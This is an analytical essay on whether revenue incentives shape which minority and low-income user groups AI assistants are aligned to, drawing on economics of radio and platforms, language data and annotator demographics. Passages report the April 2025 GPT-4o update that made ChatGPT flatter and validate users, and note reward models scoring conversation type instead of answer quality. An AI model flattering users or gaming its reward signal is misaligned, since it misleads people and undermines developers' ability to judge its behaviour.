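# How commercial incentives affect which minority users AI models are aligned to

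## What aligning an assistant involves and what the claim about money says

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini begin as models that predict text. Their developers then train them further, on example answers, human judgments and written rules, until they answer questions helpfully and decline some requests. This second stage, called post-training, shapes much of an assistant's manner and many of the values its answers express. Users speak different languages, some cannot see the screen, and they disagree about religion, family and politics, so developers have to decide whose judgments to collect and whose problems to test for. Companies that need revenue pay for most of this work. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2024; WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) argues that developers generally see less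 profit in building AI for small groups and for poor ones. Whether developers therefore put less effort into aligning assistants to these groups, and whether the groups get a worse assistant as a result, are empirical questions.

About 94 million people speak Hausa, most of them in Nigeria, where yearly economic output per person is about $1,600, and Niger, where it is about $740. Iceland has roughly 370,000 citizens and an output of about $107,000 per person. A company that wanted to reach the most people would work on Hausa before Icelandic, since Hausa has some 250 times as many speakers. But if it wanted subscribers, it might well start with Icelandic, because a plan at $20 a month would cost 15% of output per person in Nigeria and 0.2% in Iceland. This is despite the Hausa economy being larger in total. Even if every Hausa speaker produced only as much as the average person in Niger,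 together they would produce about $70 billion a year, against about $40 billion for Iceland, but people that poor have little left for software after food and rent.

According to the Government of Iceland's *Head start for Icelandic*, a press release from the day OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its model GPT-4, Icelandic was the first language other than English in that model's development phase. The menu of interface languages in OpenAI's *How to change your language setting in ChatGPT* includes Icelandic, Danish and Estonian, but not Hausa. These choices could reflect commercial incentives, but OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* traces the Icelandic project to the initiative of Iceland's president, and 40 volunteers did the judging. The ChatGPT menu also includes Amharic, Somali and Burmese, whose speakers live mostly in countries about as poor as Nigeria or poorer. Google offers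 both Hausa and Icelandic among the nearly 100 languages of AI Mode, its conversational search, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Works In 53 New Languages* (2026). A menu shows only which languages a company offers, which may have little to do with how well the model writes them.

### The steps of post-training

A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text from vast quantities of internet writing, most of it in English and other major languages. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the next step is to train the model to imitate ideal responses that people or existing models have written for a broad set of prompts. The company chooses both the writers and the prompts. If nobody writes example answers in Hausa, the model has to apply to Hausa what it learned from examples in other languages.

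Next, a person compares two or more answers to the same prompt and marks the best one. Records of these choices are called preference data. The Icelandic volunteers saw four answers from GPT-4, chose the best and edited it into an ideal one, so each item gave the developer both a preference and an example. OpenAI reports that the method gives results with 100 examples, whereas the same team's earlier attempt to train GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples was disappointing. GPT-4 was also a much stronger model, so the method does not account for all of the improvement. If a similar number of examples is enough for other languages, a first round of judging is cheap, and its cost alone would hardly explain why a company leaves a language out.

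A company can also collect judgments from its users through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. It does not select these judges individually, and the people who use the product most have the most chances to click, so the data will lean towards them unless the company corrects for it.

Asking a person about every answer would be far too slow, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to score the answers people preferred above the ones they rejected. They then use its scores in place of human judgments. When people disagree, fitting one set of scores to their judgments can favour a majority, even if the company has consulted everyone. Elle (2025) found in *Reward Model Perspectives* that reward models were poorly aligned with the opinions of several demographic groups.

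Reinforcement learning uses the scores to train the assistant. The assistant writes answers to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and each update makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they agree with the company's written rules, and whether users like them. The relative weight of these signals shapes the assistant's behaviour, so the company is again deciding whom to listen to when it sets how much user approval counts.

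Written rules are a separate step that enters the process more than once, as a reward signal during training and as a standard for testers afterwards. OpenAI's rules are set out in the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The people who draft such rules settle questions on which users disagree, and they can do so without counting how many users hold each view.

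The last step is testing before release. In 2025 OpenAI used fixed question sets, hands-on trials by in-house experts, safety evaluations and A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new model and the company looks at their ratings and usage. These tests can miss problems they don't measure, as happened with an update to GPT-4o that April. The update made ChatGPT flatter people and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI thinks a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably contributed. The update did well on the question sets, and the trial users liked it. Some of the experts felt the model was slightly off, but no release test measured flattery. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days later.

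That failure affected users in general. A failure confined to a small group would be even harder to spot, because averages over a small sample of users would hardly move if an update damaged the assistant's Somali and pleased everyone else. Developers would need a test in Somali to detect the damage. They do run some tests of this kind. The system card, or release report, for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 lists multilingual work among the areas tested.

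### Three ways to count a group

A company that wants to consult its users "in proportion" must choose what to measure. Headcount weighting counts each person once. Usage weighting counts a group by how much it uses the product, and revenue weighting by how much money it brings in. The table shows all three for the same hypothetical user base of 100 million people.

| Invented group | People | Messages per person per month | Revenue per person per month | Share by headcount | Share by usage | Share by revenue |
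| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: speakers of a large language in poor countries, on free accounts with advertising | 70 million | 4 | $0.10 | 70% | 28% | 14% |
| B: students in middle-income countries, a few of them subscribers | 25 million | 24 | $0.60 | 25% | 60% | 30% |
| C: office workers in a small rich country, with accounts their employers pay for | 5 million | 24 | $5.60 | 5% | 12% | 56% |

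Each method gives the most weight to a different group. If the company buys 1,000 preference comparisons, group A supplies 700 of them by headcount, 280 by usage and 140 by revenue, while group C supplies 50 by headcount and 560 by revenue. A company can end up weighting by usage or revenue without intending to. Training on clicks from its own product produces something close to usage weighting, and the weighting shifts towards revenue if it collects complaints through its sales staff.

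None of the three is a measure of need. If the starting model already writes group C's language well and group A's badly, reaching equal quality might require giving A more than even its 70% share. Usage and revenue also depend on past quality. People abandon an assistant that garbles their language, and their low usage then looks like a lack of interest in the product.

### Minority and unprofitable are different things

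Under revenue weighting, Group C does best although it is the smallest group in the table, and Group A does worst although it is the majority. "Minority" refers to a group's size, while "unprofitable" means that the group's expected revenue does not cover the added cost of serving it well, which may be true of a very large group.

Among real languages too, models don't always do better in those with more speakers. Only about half a million people speak Maltese, yet *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 out of 100 in Maltese and 91.8 in English on a set of dialogue games. Models have done worse in African languages with tens of millions of speakers. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested models of the GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 generation and found that results in English were consistently better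 than the African average, with Hausa in a middle band behind the strongest African languages and ahead of Wolof. However, Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili and Amharic as in English.

Disabled people and people with unusual convictions fit neither label well. A blind lawyer whose firm pays for a business account brings in more revenue than most sighted users, but blind users in a given market may still be too few to repay the cost of a dedicated test.

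The claim also specifies "expected" revenue because a company acts on its forecast. Mihalcea and colleagues question whether perceived profit matches potential profit, because people may underestimate the opportunities in smaller communities. A group can therefore miss out because a company motivated by revenue misjudged how much the group would bring in.

### The claim in four parts

The revenue-weighting claim is the hypothesis that alignment effort follows the revenue from user groups more closely than their size or needs. If it is right, preference data, release tests and fine-tuning effort each follow revenue, and assistants express a narrower range of values as a result. Any one of those three could follow revenue without the other two doing so.

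If companies collect preference data according to where they earn revenue, the people whose judgments they collect should resemble their paying customers, and people from a new market should appear in the data once customers there start paying. If the claim is false, companies recruit in proportion to population, or wherever people will do the work cheaply in English. Mihalcea and colleagues cite a 2018 survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, which found that 75% of workers were in the United States and 16% were in India. Revenue might explain the American share, but it hardly explains the Indian one. Recruiting people who can work in English could explain both.

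Launch decisions show which test failures a company takes seriously. If the claim is right, a company will delay a model that fails tests in German or Japanese but release one that fails them in Hausa. Stopping a release because of a failure in a low-revenue language would be evidence against the claim, as would allocating tests by the number of speakers or the severity of possible harm.

Fine-tuning effort means the staff time, computing power and example answers that a developer devotes to a group after the initial training. The cleanest test would compare two languages that have about the same amount of digital text but whose speakers have very different incomes. The claim gains support if developers regularly put more effort into the language with richer speakers, and loses support if they treat the two similarly or give priority to the languages their models handle worst. Icelandic is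 ambiguous evidence because its speakers are rich and it did receive effort, but Icelanders supplied much of that effort themselves.

The part of the claim about values is the hardest to test, because the range of values could narrow for reasons other than revenue. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that mainstream systems have repeatedly expressed priorities close to those of WEIRD populations, and notes earlier warnings that the shared environments in which companies align their models can narrow the range of values. If revenue is the cause, the range should narrow during post-training towards what paying customers believe, and shift when the customers change. This part of the claim fails if the same skew exists before post-training, or if it matches the values of the developers' staff better than those of their customers.

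### Rival explanations and the missing budgets

Scarce data is the simplest alternative explanation. A model learns a language mainly from text, and some languages have very little digital text. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) used eight features of each language to predict whether a model's knowledge of that language's structure would be high, middling or low. In all three models tested, the features that measure digital resources were the best predictors. Similarity to English ranked third, ahead of the language's vitality and the region where people speak it.

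Initial training may shape a model's values as well as its skills. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models favoured words related to agency (roughly, achievement and self-direction), while the Gemma-based models favoured words related to communion (warmth and belonging). The difference persisted when the preference data and fine-tuning process were identical. A company that paid for judgments from a wider range of people might therefore change its assistant less than it hoped.

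Another explanation is the developers' own culture and rules. Mihalcea and colleagues point out that a few countries dominate AI research and development. People from those countries write the principles and test the models. OpenAI concedes that its in-house testing involves some judgment and taste. Staff can leave out a point of view simply because none of them holds it, regardless of how much the people who do hold it would pay.

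Law and public policy can also encourage support for smaller languages. Maltese is one of the European Union's 24 official languages, and under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, anyone who writes to EU institutions in a treaty language is entitled to an answer in that language. This duty doesn't bind AI companies, but it gives public bodies a reason to want assistants that handle Maltese. According to a paper from the Government of Iceland, the country's own initiatives made its collaboration with OpenAI possible.

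These explanations are hard to separate from revenue because they tend to favour the same people. Rich countries put more text online, employ more AI developers and can afford a language policy. A simple correlation between a group's income and the quality of its assistant would therefore support every explanation.

Companies do not publish alignment budgets by user group, so most of the evidence is indirect: benchmark scores, lists of supported languages, prices, the make-up of public preference datasets, and what developers choose to say about their methods. Revenue by language is just as hard to find, so researchers use substitutes. Hakimov and colleagues, for example, use the economic weight of a language's speakers. By that measure Hausa, at $70 billion or more, ranks above Icelandic, although Icelanders may well buy more subscriptions.

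## Why a small or poor group may not repay the cost of serving it

A company choosing between Hausa and Icelandic would want to know what the work costs as well as what the speakers might spend. The judging, example answers and tests that good Hausa requires cost about the same whether 100,000 people use the result or 50 million do, so they are a fixed cost. Revenue, by contrast, grows with each new user. The work pays for itself if

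*potential users × rise in the share who use the assistant × yearly margin per user > fixed cost*

The margin is the yearly revenue from a user, through a subscription or advertising, minus the computing cost of answering their questions.

Suppose a company could improve its assistant in two hypothetical languages. In each, the improvement costs $2 million and raises the share of speakers who use the assistant by 10 percentage points. The richer language has 5 million speakers and a yearly margin of $20 per user, so the company gains 500,000 users and $10 million a year. The poorer language has 50 million speakers and a yearly margin of 20 cents per user, so the company gains 5 million users but only $1 million a year, half of what it spent. Based on one year's figures, the company would improve service only in the richer language, although the poorer one would have brought in ten times as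 many people.

Serving the poorer language would break even if it had twice as many potential users, twice the margin or twice the rise in use, or if the work cost half as much. A company has to guess at all four. Speakers who are offline are not potential users, and Mihalcea and colleagues put groups with limited or no internet access at 37% of the world's population. The rise in use may be small if the speakers with the most money already use the assistant in English. For example, a banker in Kano who already uses it in English might welcome better Hausa, but the bank would not buy a second subscription because of it.

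The margin can also be negative. Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat, points out in a commentary for the policy institute CEPA that some languages need more tokens than English to express the same content, which makes each answer slower and more expensive. If answers cost more to produce than their readers bring in, a larger population increases the loss.

The $2 million fixed cost may be far too high, given how few examples OpenAI needed for Icelandic. Training in one language can also improve a related one. If the work cost $200,000, the poorer language would repay it five times over in the first year. The argument that poor groups cannot repay the cost of serving them therefore depends on evidence that serving them is expensive.

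The cost of serving a group depends partly on history. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, compared languages' strength offline with their presence online, measured through web pages, Wikipedia articles, datasets and models. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but minimal presence on the platforms that matter most for training, while Icelandic has a disproportionately large presence. Khanna and Li attribute such gaps to colonial rule and to a lack of investment in digital infrastructure since. If they are right, a developer might turn Javanese down because starting with so little text would make it too expensive to serve, even if its speakers were willing to pay.

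### What the company leaves out of its sum

A project that loses money for the company can still be worth more than it costs. Suppose each of the 5 million new users of the poorer language gets $1 a year of benefit beyond what they pay, for a total of $5 million. The company takes in $1 million and spends $2 million, so it loses $1 million, but the company and the new users together are $4 million better off. The project is worthwhile as long as the new users gain more than 20 cents each on average, but the company counts only its own loss.

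The sum also leaves out the benefit to people who already use the assistant. If 10 million speakers get clumsy answers now, and better ones would be worth 50 cents a year to each of them, that adds $5 million a year. None of it counts towards the company's return, because these people would have stayed anyway.

These dollar figures understate how much poor users stand to gain or lose. Economists usually measure a benefit by what someone would pay for it, and a farmer living on $700 a year cannot pay much for anything. A lawyer might pay a hundred times as much as the farmer for the same help with a letter without needing it more.

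### Preference externalities in American radio

Radio has a similar cost structure, since a station costs the same to run however many people tune in. *Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 1999) used radio to study how people affect which products are available to others. A preference externality is the effect that people with similar tastes have on one another by making a product for those tastes worth supplying. Waldfogel's example is a resident of Fargo, North Dakota, who wants Afghan food and will find a restaurant only if enough others there want it too.

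The study compared 246 American radio markets in 1997, which averaged 24.5 commercial stations. Each additional million residents was associated with 2.1 more stations and 1.2 more programming formats, after adjusting for region, ethnic make-up and commuting by car. People in larger markets were also more likely to be listening at any given time.

Waldfogel then asked who benefited from whom. Black and white listeners had very different tastes. Just over half of Black listening went to two formats that drew less than 2.5% of everyone else's listening. The average market had 1.9 stations in formats with a mostly Black audience. The table shows how stations and listening differed between markets with more and fewer residents of each group. "White" here includes everyone who is not Black, and the listening share is the percentage of a group that listens for at least five minutes in an average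 quarter-hour.

| One million more residents | White-targeted stations | Black-targeted stations | White listening share | Black listening share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | +4.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 points | no significant effect |
| Black | −12.8 | +6.9 | no significant effect | about +3 points |

A million is a very large change for the Black population, which averaged 190,000 in the 100 markets with separate listening data. The estimate comes to about 0.7 of a Black-targeted station per 100,000 Black residents. So Black listeners' choice of stations grew with the local Black population, not with the white population. The pattern for Hispanic listeners was similar but less certain, because only 51 markets had the data.

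The negative numbers arise when people who had accepted a second choice switch to their first. Waldfogel illustrates this with fruit sellers who each need ten customers to stay in business. Five people eat only apples, and five prefer bananas but will eat apples, so an apple seller can survive. Then five people arrive who eat only bananas. A banana seller can now attract ten customers, the apple seller is left with five and closes, and the apple eaters get nothing. Similarly, in markets with no Black-targeted radio station, Black listeners tuned in to white-targeted ones. As Black-targeted stations appeared, many of these listeners switched, and some white-targeted stations presumably lost the listeners they needed to stay in business.

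The same data show that how much people use a service can be a poor measure of how well it serves them. At a given time, 17.3% of Black residents were listening in markets without a Black-targeted station, almost as many as the 18.3% in markets with four or more. Yet where there were four or more, two thirds of Black listeners chose Black-targeted stations. A company that looked only at total listening would have concluded that nothing was missing in the markets without them. Likewise, heavy use of an assistant in Nigeria would not show that Hausa speakers are content to write to it in English.

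Waldfogel's study compares cities at a single time rather than following them as they grow, so other differences between large and small cities could explain part of the result. Having fewer options also does not prove that the market treats a minority badly. A station for very few people may cost more than it is worth to them, and Waldfogel accepts that it may be best for small groups to have fewer options. In *Race and radio*, Siegelman and Waldfogel (2001) explain that this is not best when programming is worth more than it costs but advertising revenue does not cover the cost, which they expect to happen more often with small minorities.

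Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, tried to measure this bias, which can arise even if no station owner is prejudiced. They estimated what radio stations cost to run, then worked out how much weight a planner would have to give each group's welfare to choose the stations that existed. The planner would have to value a white listener's welfare two to three times as highly as a Black listener's, and a non-Hispanic listener's 1.5 to 2 times as highly as a Hispanic listener's.

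Like radio stations, AI assistants have fixed costs, and few differences in taste are as sharp as a difference in language. But a radio signal reaches one city, whereas an assistant can serve Hausa speakers in Kano, Niamey and London from the same model. Waldfogel expected the internet to help people with unusual tastes for this reason. Pooling speakers across the world solves the problem of being few in any one place, but it does much less for a large group that is unprofitable because its members are poor. Waldfogel's estimates relate the number of stations to the number of people in each group, not to their incomes, so they support the idea that small groups get less but don't show what effect poverty has.

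A radio station can also broadcast only one program at a time, whereas an assistant can answer in Icelandic and Hausa at the same moment. The two languages compete for the developer's staff and budget, but improving one need not damage the other. But an assistant that gives everyone the same default answer on a question of values, such as how to treat elderly parents, resembles a town's only newspaper, which has one front page for all its readers. When many new readers with similar tastes arrive, the editor may change the page to suit them, and readers with other tastes can end up worse off than before.

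### Quality and the marginal buyer

Unlike a radio station, which either exists or doesn't, an assistant usually has some ability in a language already, and the company decides how much to improve it. The economist Michael Spence analysed this kind of choice in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). A monopolist that charges everyone the same price sets quality to suit the marginal buyer, who is only just willing to pay. Other buyers may value an improvement much more or much less, but they will buy either way, and the price does not reflect how much they value it.

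P(x, q) is the highest price at which the firm can sell x subscriptions of quality q, which is the most the last buyer will pay. A small improvement in quality lets the firm raise the price of all x subscriptions by the amount that this buyer values the improvement, ∂P/∂q. The firm gains x · ∂P/∂q and makes the improvement if this exceeds the extra cost. The benefit to buyers is x times the *average* value they put on the improvement, which can be higher or lower than the last buyer's value.

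Suppose an assistant has a million subscribers, and making it work properly with screen readers, the software that reads a display aloud, would cost $2 million a year. The subscribers closest to cancelling would pay only $1 a year more for this, because few of them need it. The average across all subscribers is $3, because some blind users value it at hundreds of dollars. The company could raise its price by $1 without losing the subscribers closest to cancelling. That would bring in only $1 million, so the company doesn't make the improvement, even though it is worth $3 million to subscribers. If the subscribers closest to cancelling would pay $3 more and the average were $1, the company would collect $3 million for an improvement worth $1 million, and would go ahead.

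Under Spence's result, firms respond to customers who are undecided about buying, and these can include poor people. A blind lawyer with no good alternative has little influence in this example because the lawyer will not leave. If the subscription costs $20 a month, the person hesitating over it may well be a student in Nairobi, which gives the company a reason to care what that student wants. People who could never afford the plan have no influence through its price.

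The model fits AI companies imperfectly. They sell several plans at different prices and negotiate with large customers, so they can charge more to some of the users who value quality most. They can also learn from complaints and ratings what users want when they can't infer it from prices. But even if a company learns that blind subscribers badly want something, providing it brings in no extra money from them if they would have stayed without it.

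Users who pay nothing need a different model, such as the one in *Multidimensional Platform Design* (Veiga, Weyl and White, 2017). In it, users differ in how valuable they are to a platform, for example because advertisers want to reach them or because they attract other valuable users. When the platform considers a new feature, it weighs both Spence's effect and a "sorting effect", which is large if the people who especially like the feature are also the most valuable. Newspapers do not print a separate edition for wealthy readers, but advertisers pay more to reach them, so an editor has a reason to fill the paper with things they like.

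Suppose two improvements to a free assistant cost the same and would each attract a million people. If advertisers pay $10 a year to reach each person in one group and 50 cents in the other, the company earns $10 million a year from one improvement and $500,000 from the other. This example models the revenue-weighting claim without assuming subscriptions. Users probably affect one another less than on a social network, because people rarely use an assistant to meet each other. The model describes what a profit-maximising platform would do, so it is not evidence that any AI company does it.

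### Where OpenAI's revenue comes from

Neely (2026), in *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*, reports that about 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, mostly on the free tier, and that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion through November. That is an average of roughly $42 a year per weekly user, but hardly anyone pays close to that amount, because free users pay nothing and a subscriber at $20 a month pays $240 a year.

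Much of the money comes from employers. 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, says that consumers provided about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 and businesses about 40%. By August, chief financial officer Sarah Friar was telling shareholders that most revenue came from businesses, which the company had not expected until the end of the year. In July, consumer revenue rose 20% and business revenue 32%. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that business sales had more than doubled since July. That report's total of nearly $70 billion was well above the later figure of $50 billion, so its growth rate may also be unreliable. OpenAI says that its annualised business revenue doubled in the third quarter.

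If consumers provide less than half of the $50 billion, and all of that comes from $20-a-month subscriptions, there are at most about 104 million subscribers, or 9% of weekly users. Cheaper plans would raise this estimate and more expensive ones would lower it.

The shift towards business matters for minority users because the employer becomes the customer. An employer will pay for the languages its staff work in, which may not be the ones they speak at home. A Nigerian bank that does its paperwork in English gives OpenAI little reason to improve its models' Hausa, even if half the staff speak it. An accessibility requirement in a large contract could instead make a small group of disabled employees commercially important.

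On December 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company's guiding measure was now "time-discounted revenue" instead of the number of users. According to Neely, the memo says OpenAI will sometimes "build for people and companies who can pay for a new capability" before it can offer that capability to everyone. OpenAI is keeping its free and cheap tiers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the change as favoring short-term revenue over a larger user base.

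This is unusually direct evidence that a leading developer ranks users by what they can pay, at least when it decides who gets a new capability first. The quoted passage covers only the order of product launches, not whose judgments OpenAI collects or which languages it tests. Until December 2026, OpenAI still treated the size of its user base as a measure of success, so any neglect of poor groups before then happened while they still had some weight in its goals. If the revenue-weighting claim is right, the gaps should widen from 2027.

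Discounting also works against poor groups directly. The poorer language in the example returns $1 million a year on an outlay of $2 million, so without discounting it breaks even after two years, assuming the improvement needs no upkeep. If the company discounts future revenue at 10% a year, it breaks even in the third year. At 30% it breaks even in the fourth, by which time it may have replaced the model several times. The richer language repays its cost within three months, so discounting barely affects it. Brockman also told staff to plan six months ahead instead of two years because AI was changing so fast, and a project that needs three years to pay off is hard to justify in a six-month plan.

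### Reasons to serve people who pay little

Advertising gives a company some return on people who will never subscribe. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that advertising in ChatGPT had reached an annualised $1 billion by the end of August 2026, or about 83 cents a year for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. A group whose members brought in a quarter of that average would bring in about 21 cents per person a year before computing costs, close to the margin of the poorer language in the example. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in as much as the advertising shown to nearly 290 average users. But ChatGPT's advertising began only in February, and the amount per user could grow a great deal.

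Ji and colleagues also use a mathematical model to show why a company that sells no advertising might offer some people nothing. Their platform chooses the quality, price and amount of advertising for each of its plans. It cannot see how much each person values quality, so anyone can pick any plan. If it offers a decent cheap plan, some customers of the expensive plan will switch to it unless the company lowers the expensive plan's price. Suppose people's valuations, θ, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After subtracting the revenue lost this way, a person is worth 2θ − 1 to the company per unit of quality, which is negative for everyone below one half. A platform that sells only subscriptions therefore gives half the population no useful service, even though its costs are low enough to serve them.

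If better service also makes advertising more valuable, some of these people become worth serving. In the model, they gain a useful assistant, while people on plans with some or no advertising lose. The plans with some advertising get worse, which makes them less attractive alternatives to the ad-free plan and lets the company charge more for it. A moderate limit on advertising can leave users as a whole better off than either a ban or no limit. These results depend on the assumption that good answers raise advertising revenue. Ji and colleagues take this assumption from what platforms say about their products and do not measure it.

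Quality in this model means a stronger AI model, more computing per answer or more messages per day. An advertising-funded plan could give a Hausa speaker all of these and still write poor Hausa, because better Hausa requires fixed-cost work on the language. Advertising raises the margin in the profit condition, but whether the increase is enough to justify that work depends on how much advertisers will pay to reach Hausa speakers. They will probably pay little, for the same reason that few Hausa speakers subscribe.

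People who bring in little now may bring in more later. A student who learns to rely on a free assistant may one day choose software for an employer, and a company may also want to win these users before a rival does. If the margin in the poorer language grew by 25% a year from 20 cents, the work would pay off in the third year even at the 30% discount rate. A company that expects such growth could reasonably lose money on a young and fast-growing population for some time. Brockman's memo suggests that OpenAI is now less willing to accept such losses.

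Falling computing costs help poor groups more than rich ones. Suppose a user of the poorer language brings in 80 cents a year and costs 60 cents to serve, leaving a margin of 20 cents. If the computing cost halves, the margin rises to 50 cents, the yearly return rises from $1 million to $2.5 million, and the work pays for itself within a year. For a user who brings in $20.60, the same saving raises the margin from $20 to $20.30, which doesn't change the company's decision. Ji and colleagues note that the price of running a model of given ability has fallen sharply, and in their model cheaper computing leads the platform to offer better service with fewer advertisements. However, a company could also spend the savings on longer, more elaborate answers for the customers who pay most.

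Some improvements reach poor groups without anyone checking whether those groups are profitable. Once a company has trained a better general model for its business customers, the only added cost of offering it to free users is computing. Schlaepfer, writing for CEPA, argues that competition directs investment into a few frontier models built for dominant languages, and that market forces are unlikely to fund work on other languages. Yet GPT-5.4, one of those frontier models, scored as well in Maltese as in English, perhaps partly because the EU regularly translates public documents into Maltese. For languages without such a supply of text, profitability matters most for work that better general models do not replace, such as collecting speakers' judgments and testing the answers they get.

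## Whose judgments become training data

Developers get judgments from people they hire, their own users, visitors to public comparison sites and other AI models. If the revenue-weighting claim holds for this step, the people whose judgments they use should resemble the customers who pay most.

### Hired annotators and experts

The most detailed public descriptions of hired annotators date from 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so they describe past practice. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed what the developers of six model families had published about their data. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They were English speakers, 53% of them in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three quarters were under 35, and 90% had a degree. Anthropic's annotators that year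 all lived in the United States. 68% were white, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree.

OpenAI tested applicants for annotation work in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by comparing their judgments with those of its own researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement below 75% counted against an applicant. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Most of the contractors may have lived in Southeast Asia, but applicants there were less likely to be hired if they disagreed with the researchers about which answers were offensive.

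Anthropic picked the most prolific workers on Mechanical Turk without screening for agreement. It mostly let them decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful, hoping to get a range of views, but it discarded comparisons in which the worker had only the weakest preference.

A filter meant to remove careless answers can change the overall judgment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many inconsistent answers are not real preferences, so the filter may well improve the data. But people judging in a second language could also be inconsistent, and if so, a company that applied the same filter to everyone would remove them at a higher rate.

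Training data depends on who chooses the questions as well as on the annotators who judge the answers. About 41,000 of InstructGPT's comparison prompts came from OpenAI's customers and about 10,000 from the contractors. Customers could therefore influence the training without judging any answers, since the contractors spent most of their time on the kinds of question that customers asked. OpenAI limited the number of prompts it took from each user, which reduced the influence of the heaviest users.

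Chalkidis found that later reports give much less information about who the annotators are. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023 without publishing any annotator demographics. Anthropic reported adding some non-English feedback for Claude 2 but did not say how much. It is unclear whether today's annotators are much more varied than those of 2022.

Recent pay figures are also rare. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that a data-labelling company paid the 3,603 annotators of its dataset between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their education and country. They lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. If rates are lower in poorer countries, a company trying to save money has a reason to recruit there, wherever its customers live. That would fit OpenAI's reliance on Southeast Asia better than the revenue-weighting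 claim does.

The claim is probably most plausible for domain experts, such as doctors, lawyers and programmers. They cost more, and a company will most readily pay them to judge the kinds of work it can sell. Their knowledge is also often local. An American lawyer can judge an answer about a Delaware contract but not advice about inheritance in Niger, and it is hard to see who would pay a Nigerien lawyer to do that. The claim is weaker for medicine, since a doctor's judgments about treating malaria could help free users more than office workers.

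### Clicks and live tests

Collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks costs a company almost nothing, and anyone with access to the product can click, but few people do. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes those who click as unrepresentative, and much more likely to respond when something has gone wrong than when they are pleased. In one commercial system it cites, the estimated share of good answers was 34% based on the raw feedback and 83% after correction.

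The paper's correction builds on a standard method from survey research. The company divides users into groups, estimates quality within each group, and averages the results, weighted by the groups' true sizes. But it still has to decide how to measure size. Suppose 90% of English speakers and 50% of Hausa speakers are satisfied. If half of the users speak Hausa, satisfaction weighted by headcount is 70%. If Hausa speakers bring in 5% of the revenue, satisfaction weighted by revenue is 88%, which barely reflects their lower satisfaction.

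Clicks are also a poor guide to the quality of an answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving commercial chatbots, reports that people tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night, and rarely after a useful clarifying question. The ratio of positive to negative clicks also differs a lot between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a reward model can score well by recognising the type of conversation rather than the quality of the answer. It could rely on the language of the conversation in the same way if speakers of one language are more polite to the software than speakers of another. The developers stopped optimising the chatbot directly on clicks and used them only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

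User feedback influenced the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 both in training, through a new reward signal based on users' clicks, and before release, through live tests, which include side-by-side comparisons of answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some of its in-house experts had doubts about the update, but OpenAI released it "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision it has since called wrong.

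So users' approval can decide a launch, but OpenAI's account does not break these users down by country, language or plan. The test is close to headcount weighting if OpenAI samples users at random and counts each one once, and closer to usage weighting if it counts conversations. A subscriber's preference would carry more weight than a free user's only if OpenAI designed the sample or the averages to do that. After the failure, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when the live tests look good. This makes the release of a flattering model less likely, but it also shifts some influence from many users to a few staff.

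### Public comparison sites and AI judges

On a site such as Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Nobody pays the voters or selects them by country, and they need not be customers of the companies, but they do need to know about the site and enjoy comparing chatbots. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, describe Chatbot Arena's users as a narrow community whose questions lean towards coding and other practical tasks. When they applied the same ranking method to Chatbot Arena's data and to their own more varied sample, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in the PRISM sample, and some small open-weight models did much better. This may be partly because PRISM participants talked mostly about values and controversies.

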